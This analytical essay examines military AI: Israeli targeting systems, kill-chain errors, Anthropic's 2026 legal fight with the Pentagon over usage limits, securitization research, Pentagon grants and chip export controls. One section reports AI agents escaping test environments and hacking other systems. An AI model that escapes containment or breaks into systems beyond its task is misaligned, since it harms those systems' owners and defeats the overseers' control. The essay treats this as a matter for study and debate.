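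Their main examples of harm are Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, which used personal data to pick targets in Gaza. They acknowledge that neither is a foundation model. The examples show that personal data can be used to build a target list, but not that an enemy could extract enough of it from a commercial chatbot to do so.

The Pentagon has since moved partway toward separate models. In March 2025 it began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. According to the California order, Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or change a model after delivery. These restrictions protect against some kinds of interference, but not against data poisoned before training.

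*Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual guide that the AI Now Institute made with Airwars and released in July 2026, shows how military AI systems work together. Khlaaf explained it in a Democracy Now! interview of the same title. She said that armies link several kinds of AI, rather than using the single killer robot people tend to imagine, and that each one passes its errors to the next. If three steps were each right 90 percent of the time and erred independently, all three would be right only about 73 percent of the time. Khlaaf and West gave an earlier example, an Israeli program that estimated how many civilians were near a target by counting cellphones. It missed phones that were switched off and children who had none.

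People sometimes catch errors before the end of the process, however. In Khlaaf's own example, a language model mistranslated an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on an Israeli target list, but someone caught the mistake.

The guide illustrates a kill chain but doesn't reconstruct a real strike, because outsiders lack the records to do so. Khlaaf mentioned the attack on a school in Minab, Iran, which caused about 160 civilian casualties early in the 2026 war. The US military was using Claude for targeting through Maven Smart System, but she said it was still unclear whether AI had played any part in that attack.

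The military may not have the records either. On the night of February 2, 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and one strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. That month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI was to blame, a spokesperson said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

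The two statements can't both be reliable accounts of the same investigation. Airwars's finding supports part of the secrecy claim, though it doesn't prove that AI chose the target or caused the mistake. A military that doesn't record when it used AI can't work out how often AI contributes to civilian deaths, so it couldn't give Congress that number even if asked. But the cause seems to be poor record-keeping, and there is no sign that the military was protecting a contractor.

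### Speed and human judgment

The military's main argument for these tools is speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said during the Iran war that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Faster analysis could protect civilians as well as soldiers if it gave people more time to check a target.

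Khlaaf replies that people under pressure tend to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. An Israeli intelligence source quoted by Airwars spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets and called himself "a stamp of approval". In the US, the head of the agency that runs Maven said it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and that a 20-person team using it with Palantir's software had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. If those 20 people reviewed 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Nobody has said that they work at that pace, but the figures show why the time spent on review matters more than having a person give the final approval.

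### The AI agents that left their tests

Khlaaf and West dismiss the dangers of advanced AI as "speculative", and they list a model's attempts to undermine its maker's safety measures among the vague hypotheticals. Their dismissal looks less convincing after 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December.

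Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that such agents do not act "on their own will". She blamed the companies, which had told the agents to carry out cyberattacks and had run them in a very insecure environment. She worries that talk of rogue AI lets the people who build and deploy a system avoid responsibility, especially in war.

She is probably right about the blame, but an agent can be dangerous without a will of its own. Khlaaf and West themselves define safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way. An agent that breaks into computers outside its test is unsafe by that definition, whatever its instructions were. The disclosures weaken the claim that these risks are speculative. They also support the paper's complaint about the companies, because containing a dangerous test is ordinary safety engineering.

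### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the dispute over who sets the limits on military AI went to court. Anthropic's Claude was the first foundation model on the military's classified networks, and Airwars reports that US forces used it in a January raid in Venezuela and later in Iran. Anthropic's terms already let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

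On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. The Pentagon formally labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk the following week.

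Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California sided with the company on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the label. In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet a 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system.

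The Washington court came to the opposite conclusion on September 25, by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority upheld the label under a 2018 law and found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's political views. The ban on Claude in military systems therefore stands under that law. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, since the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

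The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two limits would have restricted it little, but it objected to a supplier having any veto. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, and a Pentagon official said the company wanted the military to call it in real time for exceptions to its limits. The appeals court said that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues from outside government that a supplier's control over lawful uses creates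 uncertainty during operations.

Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. It showed that it could not shut down or alter Claude once the military had it. The government then stopped relying on its warning about a "backdoor" and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

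That concession makes the label difficult to justify. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao of the appeals court also called Claude a "black box" at the May hearing. AI Now has a similar worry about foundation models, but it applies just as much to the rivals the Pentagon hired. The difference was that the government didn't trust Anthropic. A buyer may drop a supplier it distrusts, but the Pentagon's conduct suggests that it didn't fear sabotage. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, its negotiator told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

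### What the dispute means for the critique

The dispute counts against any version of the critique that says AI companies and the military have fused. Anthropic turned down lucrative work, which is the kind of evidence that would weaken the claim about profit, and it told the court that the label could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. The rest of the industry didn't simply side with the Pentagon either. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from four technology trade associations and from employees of OpenAI and Google. But Anthropic had accepted nearly all military uses, Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised its concerns, and the Pentagon still had access to AI after Anthropic's refusal.

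Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the dispute shows the military's dependence on technology companies. They report that the military was still struggling in October to remove Claude from critical systems, and that it was unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement. Taxpayers funded the development of Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and rents it back to the military. In the Second World War, by contrast, government planners dictated the terms on which industry made weapons. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise and take charge of the data systems that military AI relies on, while still buying some commercial technology.

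Their evidence shows that switching suppliers is slow and costly, which gives a company bargaining power. In this case Anthropic didn't have enough to keep both its contract and its two limits. The Pentagon could do without one supplier because others were willing to take its place, so it depends more on the industry than on any single company.

Of the critique's claims, the one about democratic oversight fits this dispute best. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Pentagon under secretary spent three months emailing each other draft contract language on when AI could be used to kill and whom it could be used to watch. By Starr's rule, Anthropic was doing an expert's job when it reported that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. It went beyond that job when it also appealed to its founding values, although a private company is normally free to decline a sale. The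 appeals court left it to the president and the defense secretary to balance the risks. They answer to voters in a way that Amodei does not, but a decision by two officials is much narrower than the public deliberation Starr had in mind. Amodei's point about outdated surveillance law is an argument for a new law, because Anthropic's contract could restrict only Claude, and the Pentagon could still buy another company's model without the same limits.

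## Academic studies of AI as a security matter

Officials can cut a debate short without help from lobbyists if they convince people that the country is in danger. Scholars of international relations call this securitization. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) follows the version of the theory that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde published in 1998. In this version, a speaker declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, usually the nation. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can take exceptional measures, such as acting in secret or skipping normal procedures. The theory explains how people come to treat something as a threat, but leaves open whether the threat is real.

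Suppose a general sincerely tells Congress that the US will lose a war with China unless the military adopts AI within two years. Members who believe him have good reason to shorten hearings, classify test results and waive rules on prices. Anyone who objects seems to be risking the country's survival. AI companies gain sales and face fewer questions, though nobody has bribed or lobbied anyone, and the "unsought" influence Eisenhower warned of could arise in this way.

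The audience can also reject a claim that something is a security threat. When Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, one court rejected the label and another upheld it. Here the government used the language of security against an AI company rather than on its behalf.

### Twenty-five texts about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to 25 "speech acts" about AI in the United States. They searched federal departments' websites for documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They also included statements by scientific groups and influential experts, and articles from CNN and The New York Times. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "militarization" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

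They found that government documents present AI in two ways. Some name an adversary and call for urgent action, while others describe conditions that could lead to harm and call for precautions. In Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20 percent of the codes and "militarization" less than 2 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, "regulation" made up 3 percent and "militarization" 11 percent. The scientists mostly presented AI as a danger to all of humanity.

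Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the language of threat to rivalry with China and to military institutions, which tend to put national security first. They don't list profit as a driver, though they note in a footnote that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay casts the US as threatened by rivals such as China, founded an AI investment firm. They did not sample AI companies as a group, so they could not have tested whether commercial interest drives such language.

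Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who work for an organization that studies global catastrophes, argue that treating AI as a national threat could make states less cautious and agreements harder to reach. It could even, in an extreme case, lead one country to attack another's data centers. Some of the measures might help everyone, however. If Washington made companies guard their models against Chinese theft, terrorists would find the models harder to steal too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer to bring AI under ordinary regulation, like medicines and aircraft. These conclusions rest more on theory and historical comparison than on the 25 texts.

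The sample can't show how common the language of threat is, because the researchers looked for government documents that already discussed security or risk. The counts may also reflect a document's subject more than its author's agenda. "Militarization" made up 44 percent of the codes in a report by the Congressional Research Service, far more than in the commission's. The service is Congress's nonpartisan research staff and has no commercial interest in AI, but its report was about AI and national security. The theory also depends on whether audiences accepted what they read, which the texts can't show.

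### What the commission took for granted

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a more pointed criticism of the commission after it published its final report in 2021. She sits on AI Now's advisory board and has opposed military automation since the 1980s, when she and her colleagues campaigned against computer control of nuclear weapons. Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, interviewed her about six premises that she thought the commission had never examined:

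- American security depends on military dominance, and therefore on dominance in AI.
- The commission was independent and had no conflicts of interest.
- AI is a single, coherent technology.
- The US is in an arms race with China.
- Flaws in AI are a reason to invest more in it.
- Autonomous weapons are inevitable.

Suchman pointed to conflicts of interest on the commission, whose members included current and former managers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. She granted that they had relevant expertise, but they also stood to gain from more spending on AI. In her view the commission began "already convinced that artificial intelligence is the answer to everything". Congress contributed to this, though. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commission was told to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security, and members with no ties to the industry would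 have received the same instructions.

Suchman also described AI as "data analytics" and said the term "AI" was mostly marketing. That description fits the recommendation systems she was discussing better than the language models and agents the military uses now. Her point about categories applies better to current systems. People can train a computer to tell cats from dogs because they already agree on which is which, but they often disagree about who counts as a combatant, and a more capable model can't resolve that disagreement.

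### Pentagon grants and the universities

Suchman later co-wrote *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), a study of how the Pentagon funds academic research. The researchers examined grant solicitations, the public notices that invite researchers to apply for money. They downloaded 46,175 from a federal database, kept the 9,292 that came from the Pentagon, and narrowed those to 7,187 PDF documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They used software to search the documents, match successive editions of the same program and sort passages into 40 topics. They then chose documents to read closely, and describe the results as indicative, not comprehensive.

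The Pentagon defines basic research as study without specific applications in mind. Widder and colleagues argue that the label obscures a military purpose. The 2024 notice for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, for example, asks for "blue sky" research but requires it to relate to long-term national security needs. An army notice for historically Black colleges says laser sensing research could help target artillery. According to Widder and colleagues, calling such work basic gives researchers "moral wiggle room" to think of it as unconnected to war.

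The notices state the military uses openly, so the label can't hide much from the applicants. It may still help them avoid thinking about those uses, but finding out would require interviews. Widder and colleagues also studied only what the Pentagon asked for, not which projects it funded or what the researchers would have done otherwise.

Eisenhower feared that government contracts would replace curiosity, and the study gives that fear some support. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon. In 2016 the fellowship program sought links between brains and machines to help people recover from brain injuries, but in later notices it sought them to connect soldiers with AI. Academics also influence the Pentagon. New techniques tended to appear in the notices soon after they became popular among academics. In 2017 and 2018 the Pentagon was still resisting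 deep learning, the method behind today's AI. It criticized the method's "crippling fragility" in one notice and barred applicants from using it in several.

Widder and colleagues also describe a habit they call "one small problem". In a funding notice, the funder praises a method, admits that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix it. Marijn Hoijtink makes a similar argument in a collection by Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025), *Myth, Power, and Agency*. She says that militaries treat failed experiments as lessons for the next one, so failure never counts against the technology. But most research proceeds like this, and some flaws are worth fixing. The habit is more suspicious when the same promise recurs. In 2010 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted a camera that could recognize what people were doing. In 2022 it sought similar abilities again,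 with a human analyst helping the machine, although computer vision had improved greatly in between.

Meredith Whittaker, who cofounded AI Now and used to work at Google, argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that technology companies now have the kind of influence over universities that the military once had. She says recent advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies control, so academics who want to work on the most advanced systems depend on those companies. This leaves critics of the industry, inside universities and out, in what she calls a "treacherous position". Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, sees another parallel with the Cold War in scientists who seek influence in government while hiding that they invest in technology companies or consult for them.

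Whittaker and Wallach both worry about private money, but Whittaker's argument has a stronger basis, because a shortage of computing power limits what researchers can do regardless of what donors want. Dependence on companies doesn't by itself make research military, though. A university could rely on Google for computing and the Pentagon for grants, and the two might want different things from it.

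### King's "military-tech complex"

In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), Anthony King, a sociologist of war at the University of Exeter, draws on accounts from 126 people in the armed forces, government, think tanks and technology companies of the US, Britain and Israel. He concludes that AI will not replace commanders. Armies use it mainly to process data for planning, choosing targets and cyber operations, and to do that they have to reorganize themselves around people who understand the software.

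In the Cold War, a contractor built a plane and handed it over. Software and data need constant revision, so companies now send programmers to work beside officers in operational headquarters. King calls this a "military-tech complex". Ukraine has fought with help from Google, Microsoft, Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX's satellite network, Starlink. He worries that private companies will increasingly influence how countries fight, and he expects the new complex to become as powerful as the Cold War military-industrial complex.

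Lawrence Freedman (2026), a British historian of strategy, reviewed *AI, Automation, and War* for Foreign Affairs. The Portobello Bookshop's page for the book quotes him calling it "informative and thoughtful" and refreshing because it is grounded in current military practice. According to an abstract of the review, the military relies on companies such as Microsoft and Palantir, whose commercial interests around the world complicate their relations with any one country's armed forces.

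King agrees with the activist critics that the partnership is powerful and raises serious political questions. But he treats it mainly as something armies need to use AI at all, whereas the activists see it as a product of lobbying and hype. He also recommends very little. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), a review from the left, found the book "light on both jargon and normative positions". King's access to insiders lets him describe work that outsiders rarely see, but insiders have reasons to emphasize how useful their tools are and how firmly people control them.

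In another review, Alnajar thinks that the evidence in King's book undermines its confidence in human control. Israel's Gospel system raised the number of targets found in Gaza from 50 to 100 a year to 100 a day. King argues that commanders who defer to a machine are still making a collective human choice, but Alnajar replies that choosing to defer is different from meaningful oversight. Alnajar is right, and most of AI Now's safety argument still stands even if King is correct that machines won't take command.

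### Commercial interests and the chip controls

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, accuse US policymakers of assuming that models trained with more computing power are more dangerous. Biden's 2023 order set a training threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and export controls restricted the most powerful chips. Officials liked using computing power as a measure because they can count chips and inspect shipments, while a user's intentions are much harder to check.

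However, a limit on computing power would not cover small systems, which can also be weapons. Ukraine uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 chip. Someone in China assembled a set of images for training software to find the radars and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

Gupta and Reddie argue that because the government never defined "weaponization", commercial interests could easily reshape the rules. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips. Four months later, under Trump, it said it would withdraw the framework, citing burdens on industry and harm to diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration allowed exports of H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Officials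 never had to show that a particular military danger had shrunk. Gupta and Reddie would define weaponization by what people intend to do with a system and what it can do, and have independent evaluators test for dangerous abilities.

The sequence fits their argument, but it doesn't show who persuaded whom. A new president could have preferred exports without any pressure from chipmakers, and the revenue share gave the government its own financial interest. Computing power is also still a useful measure of some dangers. The AI agents that escaped their tests and hacked other systems came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which train some of the largest models.

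The episode also complicates the claim about profit, because commercial interests can weaken security measures as well as inflate them. Defense contractors gain when Washington sees China as a threat, but chipmakers benefit if it treats the country as a market.

### The arms race with China

Shyam Sankar of Palantir opens *The Defense Reformation* by describing an "undeclared state of emergency", in a passage that Glickman quotes. He then lists Chinese escalation in the South China Sea, Iranian attacks on American bases, Hamas's attack on Israel and the casualties in Ukraine. His company profits when readers take these dangers seriously, but the events were real. A study of his language could show how he persuades people, but not whether the US is spending too much in response. That depends on what China can do, what the weapons would achieve and what they cost.

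The case for racing China assumes that AI gives an army a real advantage. If so, each country is safer with military AI whatever the other does, even if both would be safer with less of it. Neither can reliably check whether the other is holding back. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher made a cautious version of this argument. As King describes their book, they expected states to adopt military AI if only to defend themselves, but wanted people to keep control of lethal weapons.

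Some of the best evidence for this case comes from critics of US policy. Besides the images of destroyers, Gupta and Reddie report that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Tencent trained leading models on chips that complied with export controls. This makes it harder to dismiss China as a minor competitor. Widder and colleagues cite an essay arguing that people had exaggerated China's progress, but it dates from 2023, before DeepSeek released its model in 2025. They and Suchman also note that US defense spending roughly equals or exceeds that of the next ten countries combined. That doesn't settle the matter, because American forces are spread around the world and China could concentrate its own near Taiwan.

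The critics mainly answer that an arms race is partly a choice. Suchman told Hendrix that calling the situation a race makes investment look necessary and leaves out any discussion of how to slow down. Whittaker called the warnings about China "a really convenient narrative" because they make regulation look like a way to lose, according to the AI Now Institute's *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley*.

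Biological weapons offer some evidence that restraint can serve a country's own interests. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recount, the US ended its biological weapons program because it wanted to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and states later negotiated a treaty banning them. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its program. Inspectors would find AI even harder to monitor, since a military model can run on ordinary commercial hardware.

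The critics have a stronger case when they ask whether a particular measure would help against China. Rivalry may justify buying AI quickly, but it doesn't obviously justify letting a contractor withhold its costs from the Pentagon. Whether disclosing costs drives suppliers away is a procurement question that Congress could investigate without first deciding how dangerous China is.
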